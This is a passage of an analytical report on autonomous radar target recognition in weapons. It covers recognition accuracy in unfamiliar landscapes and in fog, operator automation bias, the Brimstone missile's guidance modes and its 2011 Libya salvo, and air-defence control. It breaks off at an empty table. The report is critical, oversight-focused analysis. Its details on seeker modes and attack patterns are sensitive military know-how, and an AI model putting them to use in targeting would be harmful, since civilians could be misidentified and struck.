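Inkawhich (2025), a US Air Force researcher, got a better result in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, which compared 16 models using a simple classifier that gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. The best model scored 45% in the new landscapes. But its preliminary training had included unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images from all five landscapes, and two similar models without those images in their preliminary training scored only about 21%. The sizes of the unlabelled set and the test set imply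 that at least 62% of the test images were also in the unlabelled set.

An army might gain part of this advantage by flying a radar over an area before launching weapons into it. But the model in this experiment was wrong more than half the time, even though it had been trained on the same vehicles and landscapes.

### Viewing angles and missing images

The angle between a missile's radar and its target changes quickly. If a missile is flying level at 300 metres per second, 300 metres above the ground, its radar points down at 15° to a truck 1.1 kilometres ahead. Two seconds later, the angle is 30°. The missile's software therefore needs reference images from many angles.

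To measure how much accuracy falls when an angle is missing from the training data, Shaya trained networks on images from some of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the direction from which the radar views the vehicle. They trained networks on a 60° sector of the circle around each vehicle and tested them on the rest, where the best scored 29%. Switching to a different radar band had less effect, with the best network scoring 89%.

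Filling the gaps is slow even when the vehicles' owners cooperate. Collecting the images for ATRNet-STAR took eight people six months, and labeling them then took 14 people about four months. An army can't place its enemy's newest truck in five landscapes to image it from the air.

When real radar images of a vehicle are unavailable, developers can train a recognition model on simulated ones. In one of Inkawhich's tests, models trained only on computer-generated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles had to classify real images. The best model got 74% right, compared with 99% in the standard test. That is a useful start, but the model was still wrong about one time in four with only ten types to choose from.

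Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that a long war can change the surroundings until they no longer resemble the training data. They offer no measurements, but the results from new landscapes make the concern reasonable, since a street full of rubble is a new landscape even for software trained in the same city.

### When the right answer is "unknown"

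Every test so far assumes that the vehicle is on the software's list. A real road will also have vehicles that are not on the list, and the safe answer for those is "unknown". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the ability to handle new categories of target as one of the requirements for a recogniser.

An experiment by Shaya shows what can happen when a network has reference images of only some vehicle types at the test angle. The network had such images for 30 types, but had seen ten others only at a different angle. When the two angles were 45° apart, it recognised 9% of the images of those ten and labelled 90% as one of the 30. Random guessing would have labelled 75% that way. The network had apparently learned to associate the test angle with the 30 types. It scored 69% on those types, so a user who tested only them would not have noticed the problem. The experiment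 did not test whether software can reject unfamiliar vehicle types, because the network had to choose one of the 40 names.

Shaya suggests a safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The system can check how far its viewing angle is from that of the nearest reference image of each candidate, and pass the decision to an analyst if the gap is large. A fire-and-forget missile has no analyst to consult, so its designers could make it withhold its attack when the gap is large, but it would then overlook more true targets.

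Other researchers have built classifiers that can label an object "unknown". *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that classifies range profiles, which record the strength of an echo at each distance without forming a picture. A missile flying straight at its target can collect these more easily than a synthetic-aperture image. On measured data with three classes, the network was right about 76% of the time when noise and interference were each ten times stronger than the echo. To handle unknown objects, the researchers added a method called OpenMax, which compares an object with typical examples of each known class and moves more of the score to "unknown" the less it resembles them. Their network handled unknown objects better than the designs they compared it with. But an ordinary road has far more than three classes of object, so the comparison is a poor guide to how often a seeker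 would reject a civilian vehicle.

The hardest unknown objects to reject are those that resemble something on the list. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) examines such objects in photographs, including pictures of birds and aircraft. Many rejection methods accept an object if its score is high enough, and they accepted these near-matches with high confidence. More powerful networks could make the problem worse. The paper's own method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the software has proposed. It substantially reduced false acceptances while rejecting the same share of known objects. The results may not hold for radar images, but an ambulance built on an army truck's chassis is this kind of near-match.

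### Radar, cameras and lasers in fog

None of the results above comes from tests in fog. Liu and colleagues made most of their flights on dry nights with little wind. The best public evidence on how well recognition works in real fog comes from research on self-driving cars.

*K-Radar* (2022) introduced a collection of radar, camera and lidar (laser scanner) recordings made on roads in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The radar measured distance, direction, height and speed. Fog hinders lidar much as it hinders cameras, because both use light. *K-Radar* cites several radar systems that, even outside fog, detected objects about as well as systems using cameras or lidar.

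*L4DR* (2024) gives results by weather for a system that used only radar. The measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when software finds more of the objects that are present and reports fewer that aren't. The system scored 41 in normal weather, 45 in fog and 33 in rain. Fog can't have improved the radar, and *L4DR* suggests that the labelled objects may have differed between weather conditions. Such differences may also have affected the score for rain, although rain does weaken radar signals more than many fogs do. The results are consistent with radar working about as well in fog as in clear weather, but the system was far from perfect in both.

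*L4DR* combines radar with lidar and outperformed earlier combinations of the two. A seeker with two sensors might do better than one with radar alone, at least when the fog is thin enough for the second sensor to help.

People are harder for radar to detect than cars because their echoes are much weaker, and *L4DR* gives no separate radar-only score for people. Driving also demands less of the software, because a car should brake for anybody in the road, while a weapon has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

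Supporters of radar seekers can fairly argue that a sensor that works in fog may be safer than a camera that doesn't. An operator looking at a grey video image may guess wrong, while a radar seeker has nearly the same information as on a clear day. If fog barely changes the seeker's error rate, engineers can also measure that rate in good weather and expect it to hold in bad weather. The strength of this argument depends on what the army would do without the radar. If it would fire artillery at a road without seeing it, a seeker that rejects even half of the civilian vehicles could save lives. If the operator would wait for the fog to lift, the radar allows an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and any error in it is an added risk.

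### What the public tests leave out

The largest omission is civilian vehicles that look like military ones. MSTAR has a truck and a bulldozer among its ten vehicle types, and ATRNet-STAR has no military vehicles at all. Liu and colleagues combined the two collections in a test with 50 types, and the best network scored 85%. But the military images came from an American radar in the 1990s, and the civilian ones came from a Chinese drone with a much finer resolution. A network could separate the two groups by image quality, so the test can't show whether software can tell an army truck from a similar civilian one.

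The vehicles are also unusually easy to separate from each other. Liu and colleagues parked theirs set distances apart and left out crowded scenes such as car parks. They flew the radar at 10 metres per second, far slower than a missile, and used wavelengths of 2 to 3 cm. At the much shorter wavelength of a 94 GHz seeker, the same truck can produce a different pattern of echoes.

The public collections of radar data include few examples of deliberate deception, although an enemy has good reason to try to make the software fail. They also can't be used to test whether software recognizes hostile intent, because every vehicle in them was parked for the recording and none was attacking, surrendering or carrying wounded.

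Armed forces and manufacturers have better data, including trials of particular missiles, but they keep most of it classified. A seeker in service may perform much better than these published networks, or it may fail in the same way on unfamiliar ground. After a wrong strike, an investigator would need the manufacturer's test results for the same type of terrain, viewing angle and civilian vehicles. If nobody ran those tests, the commander had no measured error rate for those conditions, even if the manufacturer advertised a high score.

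## Experiments with people who rely on machine identification

If nobody has measured the software's error rate on a foggy road, an army may rely on the operator to catch the software's mistakes. But in fog, the operator may see only a symbol on a display or a label such as "military truck". Researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's errors, and they worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice from a machine that is more reliable than the person using it.

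### What an operator has to add

The recogniser in the earlier example flagged 90 military and 100 civilian vehicles on a busy road, so 47% of its flags were right. Suppose an operator with no other information rejects one flag in five at random. That leaves 72 military and 80 civilian vehicles, so still only 47% of the attacks are on military vehicles. The operator has prevented 20 wrong attacks, but only by cutting attacks on military and civilian vehicles alike by a fifth.

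To raise the percentage of approved attacks that are correct, the operator has to approve a larger share of correct flags than of wrong ones. The odds that an approved attack is correct equal the odds that the flag was correct, multiplied by the ratio of those two approval rates. An operator who approves 80% of correct flags and 40% of wrong ones doubles the odds, which raises the percentage to 64%. If the operator approves flags at random, the ratio is one and the percentage stays the same.

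A ratio above one requires evidence that the software didn't use, although the evidence need not be an image. If intelligence expects three army trucks and the display shows twenty flags, the operator has good reason to doubt most of them, but the symbols alone give no reason to doubt one more than another.

### Cadets and half-hidden aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in obscured images. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

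Participants learned to recognise the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so it was right about half the time. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than guessing, but participants had no way of knowing this.

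| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |

The estimates in the last row are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to it. They are about double the figures above because the advice was wrong in only about half the rounds. They also give a commander a better guide to how often an operator will catch a mistake.

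Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also much better at the task. The public scored barely above chance even with clear images, so most of them had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the advice. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, so skill may not explain the difference either.

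The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, and it treats this as algorithm aversion. The cadets' 44% is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The 516 rounds analysed for the cadets are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce.

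The main comparison leaves out the five harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden and participants could not always work out the right answer. Those rounds most closely resemble conditions in fog. The cadets' low error rate comes from rounds in which they could check the advice against the image, so it may not apply to an operator who sees only a symbol.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still in testing. The paper gives two different overall rates of switching for the cadets, 6.5% and 14%, so the ratio is safer to use than the rates behind it. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it is sensible to give more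 weight to a system that really has been tested. In an earlier experiment by Spain and Bliss, people tended to confirm targets that an "expert" system had falsely identified, according to Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009). A manufacturer that exaggerates its testing could therefore weaken the operator's check on the system as well as mislead the buyer.

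### A little knowledge of AI

The public group came from a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on AI. They combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into a single score.

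People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know almost nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know the most use it about as much as they should.

The rate of switching alone can't establish this, because participants were right to switch when the advice was correct. The results for people who did badly during practice are better evidence. In this group, those who knew little about AI corrected a mistake in about half of the changes they made after AI advice, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot. The results for the highest level of AI knowledge are based on few people, though, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

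In this larger sample, participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who identified none. In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to accept a change that the AI suggested. These rounds allowed less time and hid more features, so the experiment can't separate the effects of haste and a poor image, both of which an operator in fog may well face.

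### An aid that answers "unknown"

Some identification aids can recognise only friends. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, describe a system in which a soldier sends a signal to a target and transponders carried by friendly forces return a code. If no code comes back, the result should be read as "unknown", because the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

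How a soldier should treat an "unknown" reading from an identification aid depends on who is nearby. Suppose a patrol meets 50 friendly soldiers, 50 enemies and 20 civilians, and one friendly transponder in ten fails. The aid will return "unknown" for 5 friends, all 50 enemies and all 20 civilians. A soldier who reads "unknown" as "enemy" will be wrong about the 25 friends and civilians, a third of the unknowns, whom the patrol must not shoot. This happens even though the aid never identifies an enemy as a friend.

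A team led by Greg Jamieson at the University of Toronto ran three experiments on how an aid's reliability affects people's trust in it and use of it. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary for Canada's defence research agency, reports that people's trust did not always match the aid's reliability, but still guided how they used it. In the third experiment, participants were shown the aid's reliability. Their sensitivity improved when a visibly degrading symbol represented it. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the identification and its reliability appeared in one display rather than separately.

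Sensitivity here means the ability to tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how ready a person is to shoot. Psychologists calculate it as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of enemies a person shoots, F is the share of friends, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A soldier who shoots 90% of enemies and 10% of friends scores 2.56. A soldier who is readier to fire, and shoots 95% of enemies and 18% of friends, scores the same. The improvement in Toronto therefore means that participants separated friend from enemy better, since a warning that merely made everyone more cautious would not have raised sensitivity.

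The result suggests that telling people how far to trust an answer can change what they do with it, particularly if the warning appears beside the answer. A reliability figure in a manual is less likely to help an operator who has seven seconds to decide.

However, a display can only show uncertainty that the software has detected. If a radar seeker confidently mistook an ambulance for an army truck, the display would show a crisp symbol instead of a faded one, and the operator would get no warning when it was most needed. Many methods made similarly confident errors on the near-matches in Chen and colleagues' photographs.

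### Accuracy and experience

Older work also found that trust was important in explaining whether people relied on an automated aid. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said, with the help of an aid, whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The researchers began from evidence that people ignore some aids that would help them and rely too heavily on other aids.

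Earlier reviews estimated that an automated aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth having. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this figure is an average over very different tasks and may not apply to finding and identifying vehicles. The radar networks that Shaya tested in unfamiliar landscapes scored far below 70%, although they had to choose among forty vehicle types.

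Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved several hundred correct flags in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Improving the software may therefore reduce wrong attacks by less than engineers would expect from its test scores, because the operator checks less.

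Experience doesn't reliably prevent people from relying too much on machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. But it also describes a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, meaning they more often failed to act because the machine gave no alert.

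The difference matters for weapons that fire unless somebody stops them. The cadet experiment measured errors of commission, in which an operator approves a target that the machine has wrongly flagged. It could not measure errors of omission, such as a supervisor failing to use a veto because no alarm sounded. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about a crew supervising an automatic gun, and irrelevant to a missile that nobody can call back.

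### Whether training and better displays can restore the check

Pessimists argue that a person in the loop may provide little more than a signature. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself, and describes how AI takes over parts of targeting and judgement from people. The arithmetic supports the pessimists when the operator has only the software's label, because even a conscientious operator then can't do better than chance at picking out the false flags.

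Some of these results are encouraging. Cadets resisted wrong advice about nine times in ten when they could compare it with an image, and a better display improved people's judgement in the Toronto experiment. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that the most effective designs make users verify the machine's output, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

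These findings are compatible, because the successes depended on people having information beyond the identification itself. Training can teach an operator to compare a flag with the intelligence, and extra time allows a call to a unit that can see the road. A fading symbol adds information if it accurately shows how likely the software is to be wrong. None of this helps much if the intelligence is old, no unit can see the road and the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. An army that relies on its operators as a safeguard should be able to say what evidence they will have in fog besides the radar's output.

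### Fear, fatigue and the cost of not firing

Participants in these experiments faced no consequences for their mistakes. Outside the laboratory, the right decision depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as on the probability that the target is hostile. If wrongly firing does harm W and wrongly holding fire does harm M, firing does less harm on average only when that probability exceeds W/(W + M). If an attack on a warship would kill as many people as mistakenly shooting down an airliner, the threshold is 50%. If killing a farmer is ten times as bad as letting an army truck escape, the threshold is 91%. An operator watching a road can usually wait before deciding, but the Patriot and Vincennes crews believed they might be under attack.

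Fear can also change how a person weighs the same evidence. In a model that Bryant describes, each cue raises or lowers a soldier's "arousal", and the soldier treats the target as hostile once arousal passes a threshold. Fear and fatigue can shift that threshold, so a tired soldier might fire at a contact that the same soldier would not have fired at when rested. Experiments generally supported the model, but the volunteers were working at computers and had no reason to fear for their lives.

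*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists other pressures that alter behaviour in war, including weather, injuries, impaired senses, mental exhaustion, the death of a team's leader and a member losing contact with the rest of the team. People under these pressures may make a very different decision with the same information.

Bryant's project was supposed to end with a field test, but the researchers could not find a suitable exercise. Organisers were reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment. At one candidate, a 2008 exercise in Florida called Bold Quest Plus, the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run the event and so supplied no data. An army could get closer to field conditions by planting known false target flags in its own long night exercises and measuring the ratio of the rates at which tired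 operators approve false and real flags. The result would apply to its own crews, though not to crews under fire.

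## Radar weapons in service and the limits put on them

The Royal Air Force (RAF) has had the Brimstone missile, which can find its own targets by radar, since 2005. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to pick each target, so the RAF had to alter the missile before using it there. Public information about Brimstone includes design details, trial results and one mass launch in combat, which is more than armed forces usually disclose about such weapons.

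### A missile built to find tanks

Brimstone was designed for use against massed formations of armoured vehicles, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. Mulholland (2006), a squadron's weapons leader, says in the briefing *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* that the RAF wanted a fire-and-forget missile that worked in all weathers, destroyed several vehicles in one pass and gave the crew as little work as possible. One jet could carry twelve Brimstones.

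Before launch, the missile needs the target's expected position, the points at which to start and stop searching, and the distance at which to destroy itself. It flies towards the search area and switches on its 94 GHz radar at the start point. The radar transmits continuously while changing its frequency, so the difference in frequency between the outgoing signal and the echo gives the distance. The radar scans new ground as the missile flies forward, and software detects and classifies the objects there. If the software accepts none of them as a target, the missile destroys itself.

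The crew also chooses an attack pattern. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In an area attack, three to twelve missiles calculate separate search areas from the target position and the order of release. In a column attack, each missile targets a different place in the line of vehicles, so it has to count them. If the software mistook a farm truck for an armoured vehicle, it would presumably count the truck too, which could shift the aim of the missiles that follow.

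These settings limit how much ground a missile can search, which reduces the risk of a false match. If the RAF keeps them, an investigator can also examine a person's decision about where the missile could search. But the settings don't protect a civilian vehicle inside the area. The crew of the original version probably couldn't call a missile back either, since Mulholland lists a data link among future improvements.

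The missile's size limits what its radar can distinguish. MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2023) gives a diameter of 18 cm. Even an antenna as wide as the missile would produce a beam about 18 metres across at one kilometre, only slightly narrower than the beam in the earlier example.

In trials in 2005, the RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. With so few shots, the true miss rate could plausibly be from almost zero to 23%. The hit rate is also little help in estimating how often the missile would attack the wrong vehicle. On a range with only targets, software that accepted every vehicle as a target would score perfectly, and Mulholland doesn't mention any civilian vehicles in the trials.

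### Why Brimstone gained a laser

British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, not tanks in formation. Mulholland's briefing still listed seeker software for urban environments as future work. FlightGlobal reported in 2008 that Brimstone's radar seeker and fire-and-forget method had troubled military planners since the missile entered service. The RAF obtained urgent funding for a new seeker with a "man-in-the-loop" function, meant to reduce targeting errors and harm to civilians.

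The new seeker added semi-active laser guidance, in which somebody in the aircraft or on the ground shines a laser at the target and the missile homes in on the reflected light. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a request from the RAF in 2007 led to this dual-mode version of the missile. The RAF had more than 300 existing missiles converted. FlightGlobal reported in 2011 that the original seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement and that the new one brought "the required ability to positively identify targets". The person aiming the laser makes that identification by looking at the target and comparing it with whatever else they know.

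The conversion kept the radar. MBDA's 2023 data sheet lists three modes, which fog affects very differently:

| Mode | Who picks the target | In thick fog |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | The person aiming the laser | Droplets scatter the laser light |
| Laser and radar, for fast vehicles in cluttered places | The person aiming the laser | The person cannot mark the target |
| Radar only, fire-and-forget | The missile, within the area the crew set | The radar still works |

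The solution that satisfied the rules in Afghanistan therefore fails when radar is most useful. In thick fog, a crew can either hold fire or use the mode those rules excluded.

MBDA's earlier data sheet, *Brimstone* (2017), advertises both fire-and-forget and operator-in-the-loop control, the latter as a way to meet restrictive rules of engagement. The manufacturer can sell both in one missile because the restriction is in the orders. A force can relax it for a new operation without modifying the missile, and an outsider inspecting the missile could not tell which rule applied. After a wrong strike in radar-only mode, an investigator would need to know who authorised that mode and what they knew about the traffic.

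### What "did exactly what we expected" measures

Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton, then head of the RAF, said that between 98.3% and 98.7% of the laser-guided Brimstones fired in Libya in 2011 "did exactly what we expected". Defense Media Network, a trade outlet, puts the number fired at more than 120. Two failures in 120 launches would give a success rate of 98.3%.

Other accounts give nearly the same percentage but may be measuring different things. FlightGlobal reported that MBDA claimed a "mission success rate" of more than 98% for Afghanistan and Libya together. A RAND study of the air campaign, which MBDA quotes on its website, found that almost 99% of Brimstones "hit their intended targets".

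Those descriptions don't always apply to the same shots. A missile that finds no target and destroys itself has done what the RAF expected, but it has hit nothing. A missile that follows a laser onto a civilian car has hit its intended target, even if the person aiming the laser mistook the car for a military one. For laser-guided shots, then, the figures are good evidence that the missile flew where people pointed it. They don't measure how accurately people chose the targets, or how well the missile selects targets itself, since people made the selection in those shots.

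In July 2011, according to the RAND study, a Libyan tank hid from aircraft in a narrow alley in a mountain town, and a Brimstone destroyed it without damaging the buildings around it. From a kilometre away, the missile's radar beam would have been wider than the alley, and the tank's echo would have been mixed with echoes from the walls. But a person could see the tank and mark it for the missile with a laser.

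### The radar salvo in Libya

The RAF first used Brimstone's radar-only mode in combat on 15 September 2011, the day after MBDA announced its 98% figure. NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, in southern Libya, and Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones at them. Each missile used its radar to home on a separate vehicle. Until then, crews had fired Brimstones one at a time and guided them by laser, according to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011).

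The ministry reported seven or eight vehicles on fire and said that the missiles had "most likely" destroyed or badly damaged others. That left about sixteen missiles with no observed result, although the assessment was still under way. A vehicle can be wrecked without burning, and two missiles may have hit the same one. But if all sixteen had failed and the campaign total was about 120, the success rate would have been below 90%. The later figures of 98% and 99% must leave out the salvo, rely on a fuller assessment, or count as successes missiles that nobody saw hit anything.

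The salvo provides useful but limited evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. It confirms that an air force has used this mode in war and that some of the missiles found armoured vehicles. People had already located the group, so the missiles only had to select different vehicles within it. A dense group of real targets also makes a missile less likely to encounter a false target first. The ministry gave no information about nearby civilian traffic or visibility, so the attack can't show how Brimstone performs in fog or on a road with both military and civilian vehicles.

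The salvo also does not fit neatly into the UN experts' draft exclusion for attacks on a "group of targets" that people have determined. The crews attacked a group that NATO had identified, but the missiles selected which target in it each would hit. If a lorry carrying civilians had been driving among the tanks, whether the exclusion applied would have depended on whether "the group" meant the armoured vehicles or everything in that stretch of desert.

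### Radar Hellfire and Harpy

Brimstone's designers developed it from Hellfire, an American missile that also has a radar version. Some of the US Army's Apache helicopters carry a radar above the rotor that detects vehicles, sorts them into broad classes and ranks them on a display. The crew usually picks one before launch, and the missile then guides itself to that vehicle. A person therefore chooses the particular target, although in fog they may have only the helicopter's radar to go on. In Brimstone's radar-only mode, the crew may never see the vehicle the missile will hit, even as a symbol on a display.

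Harpy, an Israeli munition, homes on the emissions of enemy radars, so it doesn't have to recognise a target by its shape. It has been in service since the 1990s and can attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A radar signal is better evidence than a truck's echo because it shows what the equipment is doing as well as what it is, but it doesn't establish who owns the equipment. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed air defence radars, and a munition that recognised such a signal would need other information to tell the two sides apart.

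Fog makes little difference to Harpy, but the munition can't detect what is around the radar it attacks. A military radar parked beside a clinic may transmit the same signal as one in an empty field. The people who set the search area have to find out about the clinic beforehand.

### How control shrank in air defence

Air defence crews have worked with automatic target selection for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined how this has changed the operator's role. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They also studied in detail how people and machines interacted in four systems that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft.

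These systems track an object by radar, calculate its speed and course, compare them with approved engagement zones and, in some cases, send an IFF query. The zones are based on the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, the command computer ranks them using rules that people programmed earlier. An operator then authorises the launch in manual mode, or has a short time to veto it in automatic mode.

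Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision and now have less control over specific targeting decisions, sometimes so little that it is meaningless. Part of the reason is that an operator may have too little time to think through a decision. The other part is that engineers automated one task after another, and each step left the operator with less to do but a harder job when something went wrong. Few people objected to any single step, and the result became an unspoken standard for how much control was enough.

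The Phalanx naval gun shows how that standard can go unnoticed. The US Navy wanted faster defences after anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. By 2017, manufacturers had produced more than 850 Phalanx systems. In 2014, the British minister Lord Astor of Hever told Parliament that, even with defensive systems such as Phalanx, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This is true of automatic mode only if switching that mode on counts as authorising everything the gun then shoots.

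In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence system seem to remain under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions instead of people, and let a person intervene. Bode and Watts reply that a veto means little unless the operator understands how the system picks targets, knows enough about the situation and can question the machine's choice.

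Their case is strongest as an account of how control can fail. They chose the four detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the study can't establish how often operators stop a bad engagement. A catalogue of features also can't show how often crews use automatic mode. The Campaign's distinction still matters because a gun firing at a missile a few kilometres from a warship has far fewer civilian objects to confuse with its target than a missile searching a road does.

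Still, the three conditions are a useful test for Brimstone. A well-trained crew could learn the weaknesses of its software and know the traffic in the search area. But in radar-only mode, nobody can question the missile's choice of target once it has been made. The crew decides only the area, the timing and the type of target, so human control depends entirely on how well it makes those decisions.

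### Radar and target selection on drones in 2026

Radar that forms images in fog is now small enough for light reconnaissance drones. In August 2026, UNN reported in *Ukrainian Vector UAVs will be able to see Russians through fog* (2026) that the German company Quantum Systems had fitted a synthetic-aperture radar to its Vector and Reliant drones. The radar sits in a nose section that crews can swap with the standard payload. The company has confirmed the installation, but UNN did not know whether Ukraine would receive the radar version or how much the extra equipment would shorten flights.

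These are reconnaissance drones, and the radar could make human control easier. An operator planning a missile attack in fog could use a drone's image to check whether vehicles were still on the road, or how many there were. The drone might look from a different direction and for longer than a missile could, which would add some independent evidence, although the radar image would still not show paint or flags. If the radar replaces the camera in the nose, the crew also can't compare radar and camera images on one flight.

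Britain still has a choice of guidance because the latest Brimstone missile retains both its 94 GHz radar and its laser seeker, according to the defence publisher Janes. MBDA's 2023 data sheet says that the MQ-9B, a remotely piloted drone, can carry Brimstone, and that the missile meets the requirements of Britain's Protector drone programme. Even when a drone carries the missile, the rules for each operation determine which modes the crew may use.

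Britain has also supplied Brimstones to Ukraine since 2022, and Ukrainian crews have launched them from trucks. A crew many kilometres from the front normally can't aim a laser at the target, so either someone closer has to mark it or the missile has to find it by radar. A video of a burning vehicle would confirm that a missile hit it, but not whether the missile was guided by laser or radar.

A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 went further in letting a machine choose its target. A small drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was part of a programme run by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and its software came from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. TechRadar reports that people set the mission's limits and pressed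 a button to start it. A pilot stayed continuously connected to the drone but did not intervene.

TechRadar does not name the sensor that the drone used to find the vehicle, so the trial isn't evidence about radar or fog. BAE Systems Bofors' account of the event doesn't mention the strike. The demonstration suggests that a small aircraft can carry software that detects, ranks and attacks a target without help from a distant computer. One success on one range can't establish an error rate, especially since radar recognition software has performed so badly in unfamiliar landscapes. The trial also had a standby pilot, a safeguard that a drone would lose in war if jamming cut its link.

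### Why a wrong strike in fog could go unconfirmed

None of these accounts describes an autonomous radar weapon killing civilians in fog, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such a strike would be hard to recognise. According to an inquiry by MPs, reported by IBTimes UK, Britain had no way of knowing how many civilians NATO's bombing had killed in Libya, even with extensive surveillance.

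To confirm a case, an investigator would have to establish that the victims were civilians, that the fog was thick at that place and time, and that the weapon had selected its target without a person designating it. Survivors may know who died but not how the missile was guided. The attacking force knows which mode the crew selected, though it may not know who was in the vehicle. A weather station ten kilometres away may have recorded clear air while the road was in fog.

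Wreckage can identify a missile without showing whether a person guided it to the target. Since the conversion, Brimstone missiles have carried both a laser seeker and a radar, whichever mode the crew uses, so pieces of the laser seeker beside a burnt-out truck wouldn't show that anyone had aimed a laser at the truck. The investigator would need the launch settings, which the force under suspicion holds.

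The force may not realise that it has made a mistake. Over Libya, observers could at least count burning vehicles. In thick fog, a camera might not find the fire, let alone show whether the truck was carrying ammunition or food. Staff may then log a success because the missile reached its search area, detected a truck and exploded.

Suppose investigators would confirm only one such strike in ten. If five had occurred, there would be a 59% chance that none had been confirmed. The real rate is unknown and would depend heavily on whether people lived nearby and could report what they saw.

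Armed forces could make these strikes easier to check by storing the guidance mode, search limits and launch time with the intelligence the crew relied on. A missile with a data link could also transmit its last radar image and the software's classification before impact. The image might not reveal who owned the truck, but the two records would show what the radar detected and how the software misclassified it.

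## What investigations found after radar-directed fire hit the wrong target

A missile that destroys itself on impact leaves little evidence, but investigators can question an air defence crew and replay the radar data it acted on. Five shootdowns show how radar-directed fire came to hit the wrong aircraft and what happened afterwards to the people who fired.

All five cases involved systems with human crews, although one system may have fired automatically. Darkness, cloud or distance hid the aircraft, so the crews had little except a display to go on, much like the operator of a radar missile in fog. Thick fog was not clearly the obstacle in any of the cases.

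| Aircraft | What the crew took it for | What hid it | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
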